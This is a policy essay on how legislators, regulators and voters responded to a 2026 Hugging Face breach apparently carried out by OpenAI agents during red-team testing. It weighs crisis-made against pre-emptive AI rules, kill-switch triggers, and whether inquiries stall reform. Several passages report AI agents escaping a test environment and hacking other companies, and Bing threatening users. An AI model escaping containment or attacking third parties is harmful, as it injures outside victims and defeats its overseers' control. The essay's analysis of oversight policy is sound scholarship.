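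Investigations need far less agreement than laws. In September Hawley opened one into OpenAI as chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Solender and Curi (2026) obtained his letter and describe it in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*. Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", complained that the company had redacted important details from its own report, and gave it until 1 October to answer 16 questions. The breach clearly prompted this investigation, although Hawley also cited the warnings from Anthropic's researchers.

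The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is a weaker example because it began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, as Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). It looked like a response to the summer's events because an official confirmed the industry-wide inquiry on 30 September, according to Reuters in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). As with the FRONTIER Act, relying on the announcement date overstates the incident's influence.

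### California, Europe and Britain

States had more room to act than Congress. California adopted another set of AI and privacy laws in September. The following month, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom in support of requirements for effective shutdown controls and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An outside audit was one of the main requirements of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair. A lawsuit applies existing law, so it isn't reform, but it can impose costs on a company without new legislation.

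State law can also become weaker. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with one based mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws through an executive order and a proposed agency statement, without a statute from Congress.

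In the European Union, the breach came just before 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission sent its first binding requests for information that month, and it can fine developers that withhold information or supply false information. The breach may have influenced what officials asked, but their power to ask came from the Act, which had set the date in 2024. European officials could compel answers within weeks of the breach because legislators had acted on predicted risks, whereas Hawley had to request answers in a letter with a deadline.

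Britain had the same warning but had no comparable statute. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Britain had neither Trump's veto nor a dispute over state laws, yet its government did not propose a bill in the first two months. American politics can explain why the FRONTIER Act stalled, but other governments can also be alarmed by an incident and decide against a new law, or at least a quick one.

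### What the midterm elections opened, and what the veto keeps closed

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress, which takes office in January 2027, will include Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047 and SB 53, who has proposed federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

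The result gives Democrats control of committees, hearings and the floor schedule, so a speaker who opposes regulation can no longer keep a bill from a vote. If every Democrat supports a bill, it will need only four Republican votes in the Senate to reach the 60 that overcome a filibuster, which a minority can use to block most bills. Hawley and Kennedy have both sponsored AI safety bills, so four Republican votes seem achievable for at least some proposals.

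A presidential veto is much harder to overcome. Overriding one takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that winning those votes would be very hard at present levels of concern, or would require rules too weak to be useful. The veto therefore still blocks the proposals Trump is most likely to reject, such as a power to halt dangerous models or a legal limit on the pace of development, but a bill he could be persuaded to sign remains possible.

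The public favours regulation more than the president does. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But these people may care more about other issues, so a Republican legislator who votes against a safety bill will not necessarily lose their support.

The first visible effect of the election was on the content of the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which the federal rules would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help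 to build new models with little human involvement.

Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. A federal floor would protect the laws in California, New York and Illinois and should win over Democrats who disliked preemption. But it would remove the uniform national standard that gave many companies and Republicans a reason to support the bill. Kahn found in environmental votes that supporters who ask for more after a shock can lose moderates, and the same could happen here. Losing moderates would make a veto much harder to override, though it would have little effect on winning a House majority.

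Lieu wanted the Kill Switch Act passed even sooner, in the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress. On 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had already elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post, which should help him if the bill does not pass before then and has to start again in January. Some Democrats also want a select committee on AI, but several incoming committee leaders oppose the idea.

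Legislators can try to avoid a veto by attaching measures to the annual defence bill, because presidents are reluctant to reject a law that the armed forces depend on. By 1 December legislators from both parties were trying to add AI chip export limits to the 2027 bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported including some. The limits would restrict China's access to chips but would not place safety duties on American developers. A scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia in late October, and reporting on sales to Chinese buyers, had increased support for the limits. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November, 18 days after the scandal broke, to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad.

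The chip rule shows that a shock could still lead to binding action in Washington within weeks. The department already had power over exports, and both parties already wanted to restrict China. Neither was true of safety duties for American developers. This suggests that a lack of alarm was not the only reason the breaches failed to produce a law.

Wiblin lists other steps the new Congress can take without the president's agreement. Committees can question company staff under oath, and the Senate can reject nominees for AI posts. Neither step creates a binding rule, but both could reveal facts about the breaches that OpenAI has not published. States may again move faster than Congress, since Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30.

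### How much of the election was about AI?

Polls show that AI mattered to many voters in November 2026, but mostly in the form of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it "major". Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe these as answers about data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* and Crowell & Moring say the combined 56 per cent refers to "AI and data centers". On either wording, voters worried about electricity bills could have given the same answer as those worried about rogue agents.

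The same poll found that 76 per cent of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community. A campaigner Nazzaro and Frazin interviewed said the buildings stand for rising energy prices and for a fear of losing jobs to AI. Jobs may therefore have mattered more than a question about data centres suggests, but these polls don't separate concern about jobs from opposition to the buildings. None of the published figures isolates the effect of the agent breaches either.

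Voters ranked AI lower on other questions. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, roughly half called government corruption and the cost of living "crucial" to their vote for Congress, a larger share than said the same of AI data centres (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). About four in ten named the economy as the country's top issue, and about the same share wanted to express opposition to Trump. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) also reports that voters were most concerned with economics.

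An issue can matter to voters without changing how they vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats, but that most Republicans opposed one and still voted Republican. Voters in the AP poll were split on which party would handle artificial intelligence better, so it is hard to argue that AI as a whole gave Democrats a large advantage. Data centres could have done so where the candidates clearly disagreed about them.

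Texas is probably the best example. Governor Greg Abbott had promoted the state as a centre of AI development, then announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who said his pause existed in name only and promised a moratorium. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia. Abbott's reversal fits the hypothesis of Herweg and colleagues that politicians respond to a problem when it threatens their re-election. But the threat to Abbott came from a dispute over land, electricity and jobs, which most voters can see near their homes, while few had personal experience of an AI agent breaking into a company.

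Voters also decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres in 10 states, and the restrictions failed in only one place, according to a Ballotpedia and CNBC tally cited by the Free Press Journal. Some of the measures are binding and others are advisory, but none governs how a developer tests or contains its models. Congress seemed to have similar priorities. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect household electricity customers from the costs of data centres. This was an early procedural vote, but no frontier safety bill had got that far.

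The data-centre backlash started well before the breaches. Fortune (2025) reported it in the state elections of November 2025, and an earlier poll found that only 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby. Even in April 2026, only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues.

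Democrats were also ahead before September. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*, from around July, showed them leading by 53 per cent to 42 in voting intentions for Congress. Cygnal's *What Is a Populist?* (2026) showed them leading by 49 per cent to 42 in early August, after the Hugging Face breach. Polling firms use different methods, so these figures can't show a decline in Democratic support, but they give no sign that the breach caused a jump.

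An investment analyst quoted by the Free Press Journal thought the election looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, while CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that it was clearly a referendum on Trump. Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes, though he has every reason to stress its role. The polls fit his estimate and CBS's conclusion much better than the analyst's view. Prices and Trump probably contributed most to the Democratic majorities, data centres helped in some states, and the breaches had little direct effect on votes.

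Any law passed in 2027 will be hard to classify as a response to the breach. Suppose the new Congress passes Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act and Trump signs it. The law would follow the Hugging Face breach, and its sponsors would probably mention the breach often. But its core would come from a June draft written before the breach, and its votes would come largely from an election decided by other issues. Estimating the breach's effect would require comparing the final text with the June draft and finding the legislators who changed their position between 21 July, when OpenAI admitted responsibility, and the first week of September, when the researchers' warnings began.

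## Are rules made after a crisis better or worse than rules made before one?

If Congress passes an AI safety law in 2027, the breaches of 2026 may have helped it pass, but that won't necessarily make it a good law. A good safety rule addresses the actual danger without imposing an unreasonable burden, and lasts long enough to matter. Crises help rules get passed, but there is no good evidence that these rules are consistently better or worse by those standards. The most developed debate about their quality concerns financial law, and each side is partly right.

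### The case for preparing for a crisis

In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments won't agree on binding global AI rules under present conditions, because the United States and China put national advantage first and companies know far more about their models than officials do. A crisis can change this because it leaves less time for decisions, makes doing nothing more politically damaging, and lets officials use emergency powers to bypass people who would normally block them.

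Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis, and they call their approach second-best. They advise having plans ready, including "off-the-shelf" treaties. Governments would settle the core duties and means of enforcement in advance, but keep the other parts modular so that negotiators could fit the treaty to the event. One of their examples is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. A US-led draft was ready years before governments agreed on the amendment. However, no sudden disaster preceded that agreement, so the example supports preparation much better than relying on crises.

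gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post on how AI safety advocates could prepare, gives three American examples. The bank rescue of 2008 grew out of a short proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew on recommendations that a congressional commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. Surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

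The PATRIOT Act also illustrates the danger of making rules after a crisis. A crisis weakens vetoes that would block bad rules as well as those that would block good ones. It helps whoever has a draft and the right contacts, and gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI.

The crises studied in the Chatham House paper had mixed results. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators made banks hold more capital, but poorer countries that the crisis had hurt had little say in the new rules. The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count, yet the Pandemic Agreement that followed has no binding commitments on fair access to vaccines or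 on long-term funding. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is more likely to produce lasting rules if it hurts all the major powers alike, has a clear cause and occurs in a field with capable institutions. Three cases can't establish this, but COVID-19 is a serious counterexample to the idea that larger disasters lead to better laws.

### The case against counting on one

A crisis can also prompt the wrong countermeasure. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht compares AI policy with the Maginot Line. France stepped up work on these fortifications in the 1930s as Germany grew more threatening, but in 1940 German forces went around them through the Ardennes.

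Leicht expects similar mistakes with AI. A cyberattack carried out with AI may look like any other cyberattack, so legislators would tighten network security and leave the models alone. By the time investigators establish what the AI contributed, the public may have lost interest. Or the first big scandal may involve a lesser harm, such as a deepfake, and give influence to groups with little interest in catastrophic risk. The EU's response to the Grok images fits this prediction, since legislators banned one use of AI while delaying broader duties. But the ban was a reasonable response to that harm, and only someone who thinks other dangers were more urgent would consider it the wrong countermeasure.

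Leicht also argues that the first shock matters most, because politicians then take positions and write laws that later shocks won't easily change. This is probably too strong, since Congress tightened aviation security after several separate disasters, and AI safety returned to its agenda in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Leicht expects near misses to make few national headlines. The Hugging Face breach made many, but it had a real victim, so it was more than a near miss.

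Some campaigners for a pause in AI development worry that an event works as a warning shot only for people who are already persuaded. Someone who already thought capable agents would be hard to contain will see the Hugging Face breach as confirmation. Someone who didn't may see a badly designed test that engineers have since fixed, and may even be reassured that nothing worse happened. Kahn's finding that Northeastern liberals were the most likely to shift after environmental disasters offers some support for this. But ChatGPT alarmed many people who had never thought about AI risk, so prior belief can't be the whole explanation. The campaigners conclude that advocates have to explain the danger before the event. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly advise governments to prepare how they will describe a crisis.

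These problems would matter less if there were always another chance, but the first large AI failure might be one that nobody can recover from. Leicht argues that the first visible harm could be large because good safeguards stop amateurs, so the misuse that gets through would come from determined groups with the resources to do serious damage. Safeguards would then reduce the number of small incidents that serve as warnings, but not necessarily the number of worst-case outcomes.

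A simple inequality shows what this argument needs. Let q be the chance that an irrecoverable failure comes before any crisis that would have produced a rule, and let L be the loss from that failure. Let r be the share of the risk that an early rule would remove, and let C be the cost of regulating early, including the benefit of anything legislators would have learned by waiting. Acting early is worthwhile if

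q × r × L > C.

Even a small q matters if L is enormous, but that doesn't by itself justify an early rule. r could be zero if the rule addresses the wrong danger, or negative if it moves development to less careful companies. Advocates of early rules therefore have to show both that the stakes are high and that legislators know enough to reduce the risk.

### Haste and erosion in financial law

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the legal scholar Roberta Romano compared the act's main corporate governance provisions with the existing research. One provision restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, although most studies had found no link between those services and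 worse audits. Romano concluded that Congress had legislated in a hurry before an election and adopted ideas that advocates had been promoting for years, with little regard for whether they worked.

In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), Romano extends this criticism to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis. She argues that legislators act when they know least about what went wrong, and that the resulting law is hard to change. Her main remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire after a few years unless Congress passes it again with better information.

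Her criticism also applies to Wilkinson and colleagues, who recommend ready-made proposals. A treaty that experts have debated for years is less likely to fit badly than a campaigner's favourite idea, but both will predate the crisis.

John Coffee, another legal scholar, replied to Romano and other critics in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He accepts that crisis laws have flaws but thinks the alternative is usually no reform. Investors are numerous and poorly organised, while banks are well funded and have a lot at stake. Only a crash makes the public angry enough to overcome the banks' resistance. Afterwards attention fades, and the industry weakens the law through amendments and lobbying over the detailed regulations. Coffee compares the intensity of regulation to a sine curve that rises after a crash and then falls. A sunset clause would force a new vote when the industry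 had recovered its influence and few voters were watching.

Romano and Coffee both think that major financial reform tends to follow crises. They disagree about whether these laws should have a sunset clause, which would make them lapse after a few years unless Congress renews them. The choice depends on whether the bigger danger is keeping a bad rule that nobody can repeal or losing a good one because lobbyists quietly let it expire.

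Later events partly support both Coffee and Romano. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatic stricter supervision of banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, failed in 2023. That looks like the erosion Coffee described, although supervisors had also been slow to use the powers they still had. By contrast, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan's review of more than 120 papers, *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), found that Sarbanes-Oxley had survived almost intact and that compliance costs had fallen. The research could not establish whether the law's benefits exceeded its costs, so neither Romano's harshest verdict nor the opposite one has been proven.

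Congress has also tried sunset clauses. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The organised interest there, the security agencies, wanted the law to continue. With an AI safety law, the best-organised interest would probably be the developers, so Coffee's worry seems more relevant. Congress could instead require a public review every few years, which would provide some of the new information Romano wants without letting the law expire by default.

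In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied which reforms last. The 1986 tax reform removed many special exemptions, but nothing stopped later Congresses from adding new ones, and they did. Airline deregulation lasted because the government abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around the new system. Patashnik argues that reforms tend to last when they break up old arrangements and lead people to make investments that depend on the new ones. Few of his cases began with a disaster, so we can't tell from them whether laws made after a crisis last longer than others. His argument suggests that an AI law requiring independent audits would be harder to repeal than one that only required companies to publish a plan, since auditors and the companies that had paid to comply would have reasons to defend it.

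### A kill switch that would probably have missed the breach

Representatives Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI's admission. But the bill would probably not have covered the breach.

The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", Broadband Breakfast reports. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, and the breach began in a test of that kind. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to third parties and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the model met neither condition.

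Lieu could reply that the agents had left the test once they broke into another company. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, covered incidents include loss of control, as well as unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A court might accept that the escape was a loss of control outside structured testing. It would be much harder to argue that OpenAI was already offering the model to third parties.

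Haste in responding to public alarm does not explain the mismatch, because the text came first. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. One supporter quoted in the sponsors' announcement praised them for acting "before a crisis forces the question" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*). The sponsors attached an early proposal to a crisis, which is the pattern Romano criticises and Wilkinson and colleagues recommend.

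The sponsors may have had a good reason to exclude testing, because red-teaming is meant to provoke bad behaviour and companies might do less of it if they had to report every failure. A better exclusion would apply only while the effects stay inside the test environment. Congress can still amend the bill, and a company that builds shutdown controls for its commercial systems may well use them on internal ones too. But on 6 August Lieu argued that the bill had to pass that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed* (2026)). The hacks involving OpenAI and Anthropic had all begun in tests, which the bill excludes. A bill drafted before a crisis therefore still needs to be checked against what happened.

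### How much evidence should come first?

Opponents of early regulation often say that legislators should wait for evidence of harm. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Companies also control much of the evidence. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

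Casper and colleagues base their solution on the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by making them document their risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures and incident reporting. They add that without a legal duty, companies have a reason not to record dangers, because the records could be used against them in court.

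This argument works well against anyone who opposes all early rules, but less well against the researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticise, who asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal policy". The two groups may mainly disagree about which measures count as highly committal. Independent assessments, for instance, cost more than registration and give outsiders access to trade secrets. Process rules can also miss the evidence they were meant to collect. A state official said the Hugging Face breach, for example, fell below California's reporting threshold.

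Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also want governments to gather information early, but they put more emphasis on building the ability to act. Under their proposal, governments would spend heavily on expert staff, model testing and secure ways of sharing information, but hold back strict rules until the need was clear. They argue that hiring experts and designing legal powers takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example of a premature rule. It regulated home taping, and personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete.

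They make the same criticism of SB 1047, which would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model and reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed runs, so the comparison overstates how quickly the threshold went out of date. Two years after SB 1047, the AI Kill Switch Act still uses a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator set and update such definitions.

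The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, sees that kind of discretion as a danger. It cites the White House's treatment of Anthropic as evidence that officials will use broad powers unfairly. It argues that the government should be able to shut down a model only if a clear threshold is met and a judge is persuaded, with a faster procedure for emergencies. It points to the definition of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's draft bill, which refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Cato also suggests changing liability law so that a company would pay for harm done by its internal agents. That could encourage better containment without giving officials new power to stop a model.

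Bullock (2026) acknowledges that a libertarian may see building capacity as giving the government new powers and trusting it not to overuse them. He can't promise that nobody will abuse those powers. A rule flexible enough to adapt to new technology depends more on the judgement of whoever holds power than a fixed rule does, though the fixed rule goes out of date.

### Laws that wait for a trigger

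Legislators can also pass a law now whose stricter powers take effect only when a defined event happens. Winter and Bullock call such rules if-then commitments, and Wilkinson and colleagues propose emergency powers that would activate automatically but remain subject to courts and public scrutiny. Banking already has something similar. Regulators score large banks on their importance to the financial system, and a bank whose score passes a set level automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

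For AI, such a law would define the trigger and require developers to report incidents or test results, so that officials could tell when the trigger had been met. Once an agency or a judge confirmed this, powers such as a temporary shutdown order would become available. Opponents may find this easier to accept than an immediate restriction, because it would impose few burdens if the danger never appeared.

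The main difficulty is choosing the trigger.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness | Would the Hugging Face breach have met it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or damage above a set level | Easy to verify | Comes after the harm | No, at the level in Anthropic's draft |
| Loss of control | Can come before serious harm | Depends on how the law treats tests and unreleased models | Probably not, under the Kill Switch Act |
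| Dangerous ability found in tests | Can come before release | Depends on the quality of the tests | Possibly, if the law covered internal models |
| Cost or scale of training | Known before the model is finished | Goes out of date as training gets cheaper | Possibly, but it would not have distinguished this model from safer ones |

Cato prefers an objective threshold, and a death count is about as objective as a threshold can be. But if the first large failure is irrecoverable, a power that begins after 50 deaths may be useless. A law could instead set the threshold at a *risk* of 50 deaths, but then somebody has to forecast the harm, which brings back the discretion Cato wants to remove.

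Incident reporting has weaknesses too. The developer usually learns of a failure first and may have reasons not to look for one. Reporting deadlines can also be too long. The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days, and even if that period had started on the first day of the attack on Hugging Face, it would have ended five days after OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility. An official may also refuse to declare that a trigger has been met, which is a real possibility under a president who calls the danger a hoax.

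Patashnik's work also suggests that few people would defend a dormant power from repeal, because it creates no auditors, experienced staff or companies that have invested in complying. The agency would then be using the power for the first time in an emergency, without experienced staff.

A law with several triggers would work better than a law with one. An AI system's escape from a test environment could be enough to require an immediate report and an independent investigation, even if nobody was hurt. Evidence of grave danger could allow the agency to order a short shutdown, which a judge would have to review within days. Unnecessary reports and investigations would do little harm, so legislators could set a low threshold for them. Regular investigations would also give the agency practice before it needed to order a shutdown. Such a law would still need enough votes to pass before a catastrophe.

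## Do commissions and inquiries drain the pressure for binding rules?

Appointing a commission or an inquiry probably doesn't make public attention fade faster, but these bodies often report after it has faded. The claim that they stall reform is therefore more convincing as a claim about postponed votes than about public interest. Researchers have tested whether attention fades faster, at least over the first few weeks, but have done much less to test whether legislatures postpone votes.

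### Why governments appoint them

Officials have both respectable and evasive reasons to appoint a commission. *A Theory of Commission Influence* (Tama, 2011) lists seven reasons drawn from earlier research on the United States. Officials may want ideas, a consensus, political cover, relief from public pressure, or a way to forestall a proposal they dislike. They may also want to break a deadlock in Congress or get around obstructive civil servants. Officials with either of these last two motives want reform but can't get it. Even political cover can help reform, because it can protect legislators who vote for an unpopular law as well as those who would rather not vote.

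One commission can serve several of these purposes. During the 2020 presidential campaign, many liberals wanted Joe Biden to add seats to the Supreme Court. According to The Conversation, he dodged the question for weeks and then promised a bipartisan commission of scholars. He appointed 36 legal experts in April 2021, and their report that December took no position on adding seats. The Senate was evenly divided, so a bill to add seats had almost no chance anyway. Even if the commission defused pressure for such a bill, it may not have hurt the bill's prospects.

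The official aims of British inquiries are also mixed. In *Public inquiries*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, Williams (2026) quotes a House of Commons committee's 2005 list of aims, which includes establishing facts, learning lessons, catharsis, reassurance, accountability and showing that "something is being done". Ministers sometimes have little choice about holding an inquiry, because human rights law requires the state to investigate certain deaths and ill-treatment. Williams gives the example of the inquiry into abuse at the Brook House immigration detention centre.

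Ministers rarely admit to evasive motives, so the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan looked for patterns in their decisions. For *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010), he used British newspapers from 1984 to 2003 to identify 620 issues on which ministers did not appoint an inquiry. He compared a random sample of these with issues on which they did. Coders rated how close the blame came to the government, treating blame on private companies and local councils as the most remote. He measured media salience by counting newspaper articles and also accounted for the government's popularity, who was prime minister, and whether the issue had come up before. He found that short-term blame avoidance, media salience and government popularity all strongly influenced the decision.

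This is good evidence that self-protection affects when ministers appoint inquiries, but it doesn't show that the inquiries protect them or delay reform. Judging by the 620 issues, ministers also usually manage without one. If inquiries reliably buried issues and had few drawbacks, ministers would probably appoint many more. One drawback, according to Goodwin and colleagues, is that a minister who appoints an independent inquiry gives up control over its findings.

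Sometimes the refusal to hold an inquiry causes the delay. Thousands of people in Britain died or fell seriously ill after the health service treated them with infected blood products. Governments resisted holding an inquiry until 2017. Its chair, Sir Brian Langstaff, criticised the "decades-long refusal" to examine what had gone wrong. The inquiry finally got the government to deal with the issue.

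### The case against commissions

Some of the harshest criticism of commissions followed the American riots of the 1960s. In July 1967, after deadly riots in Newark and Detroit, President Lyndon Johnson appointed the Kerner Commission to explain them. The psychologist Kenneth Clark, who had read the reports on earlier riots going back to Chicago in 1919, told the commission that he kept finding "the same analysis, the same recommendations, and the same inaction".

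In *Commission Politics* (1977), the political scientists Michael Lipsky and David Olson described riot commissions as part of how American officials "processed" a racial crisis, turning an emergency back into ordinary politics. Poor Black neighbourhoods had little influence in ordinary politics, so they stood to lose most from the change.

*Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007) collects similar arguments from critics of British inquiries. Diana Woodhouse wrote that an inquiry takes an issue out of the political arena and deflects controversy. Mark Bovens and colleagues wrote that officials can silence critics and regain control of the agenda by announcing that they are looking into the matter. An inquiry can also block other investigations, because Parliament and the press may have to hold back while it sits.

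British ministers have a lot of control over the inquiries they appoint. Their powers include choosing the chair, setting the terms of reference and budget, and deciding whether to accept the recommendations (Flinders, 2024, *The New Politics of Public Inquiries*). The department under investigation may therefore help decide what the inquiry examines.

Together, these arguments make a strong case that commissions weaken the pressure for binding rules. At the height of the alarm, legislators who oppose a new rule would have to vote against it in public. Once a commission is sitting, they can say that acting before the experts report would be irresponsible, and undecided legislators may sincerely agree. The affected industry has time to organise, while the rule's supporters have to sustain a campaign for months or years. By the time the report arrives, the ministers who promised to act on it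 may have left office. All of this can happen even if public concern fades no faster than it would have without a commission.

### Does attention fade faster?

Sulitzeanu-Kenan believed that nobody had tested the claim that inquiries kick issues into the long grass before his 2007 study. He tested the version about attention by comparing press coverage of 40 British events between 1984 and 2003. Ministers appointed a public inquiry into 18 of them, including the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, the King's Cross fire and the Dunblane school shooting. They did not grant calls for an inquiry at the time into the other 22, including the sinking of the Marchioness, a pleasure boat on the Thames, and the Potters Bar rail crash. Two affairs, on arms sales to Iraq and child abuse in North Wales, appear in both groups because ministers appointed an inquiry only after earlier calls had failed.

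He could not simply compare coverage before and after each appointment, because ministers had announced eight of the 18 inquiries within a day of the event. Instead he followed each event for eight weeks, counted the articles in two broadsheet newspapers, and divided the weeks into four equal periods. He then asked whether coverage fell more steeply when there was an inquiry. His model was:

salience = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × inquiry + β₃ × (inquiry × time)

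The variable "inquiry" is 1 if ministers appointed an inquiry and 0 otherwise. β₁ is the change in coverage per period without an inquiry, and β₃ is the additional change per period with one. If inquiries make attention fade faster, β₃ should be negative.

Coverage fell sharply in both groups, mostly in the first two or three weeks. The difference between the two rates of decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.229). If inquiries made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 23 per cent of the time. Neither public calls for an inquiry before the minister announced it nor the closeness of the next election made a detectable difference.

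Sulitzeanu-Kenan's early results had seemed to support the long-grass claim. In the first version of the comparison, coverage fell faster after ministers appointed an inquiry, but only between the first period and the second. He suspected that this was because ministers tend to appoint inquiries into the most heavily covered events, which have the most coverage to lose. When he chose more prominent events for the comparison group, the effect was no longer significant. Events with an inquiry still began with more coverage, averaging 56 articles per newspaper a week, compared with about 36 for the others. That gap should have made a faster decline after inquiries easier to find, so it doesn't explain why he found no clear difference.

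He thinks the same pattern explains why so many journalists, academics and politicians believe the long-grass claim. They blame the inquiry for a collapse in coverage that would have happened anyway.

The study is good evidence against a large and immediate effect on press coverage. But with only 40 events, a result that isn't significant doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Sulitzeanu-Kenan also notes that an inquiry might have effects after eight weeks, or change what newspapers write without changing how much they write. For example, a newspaper could publish just as many stories about a rail crash but replace demands for a new law with reports of the inquiry's evidence.

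The study also covers only inquiries whose main task was to investigate past events in public. Sulitzeanu-Kenan left out bodies that advise on future policy, so the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 would not have qualified. Attention might fade faster around an advisory commission than around an inquiry, because a commission usually has no grieving families or hostile questioning to keep it in the news, but we can't tell from the study's 40 events.

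### Do commissions change what people think?

A commission could also reduce pressure by changing whom people blame. A year before his study of press coverage, Sulitzeanu-Kenan published two online experiments with a total of 474 UK citizens. He tested whether appointing an inquiry makes people hold the minister less responsible, and whether an inquiry's report changes people's views of who was responsible more than other public assessments do, on the theory that people find inquiries more credible. The results supported neither idea. How credible people found an inquiry depended on whether they found its report's content acceptable.

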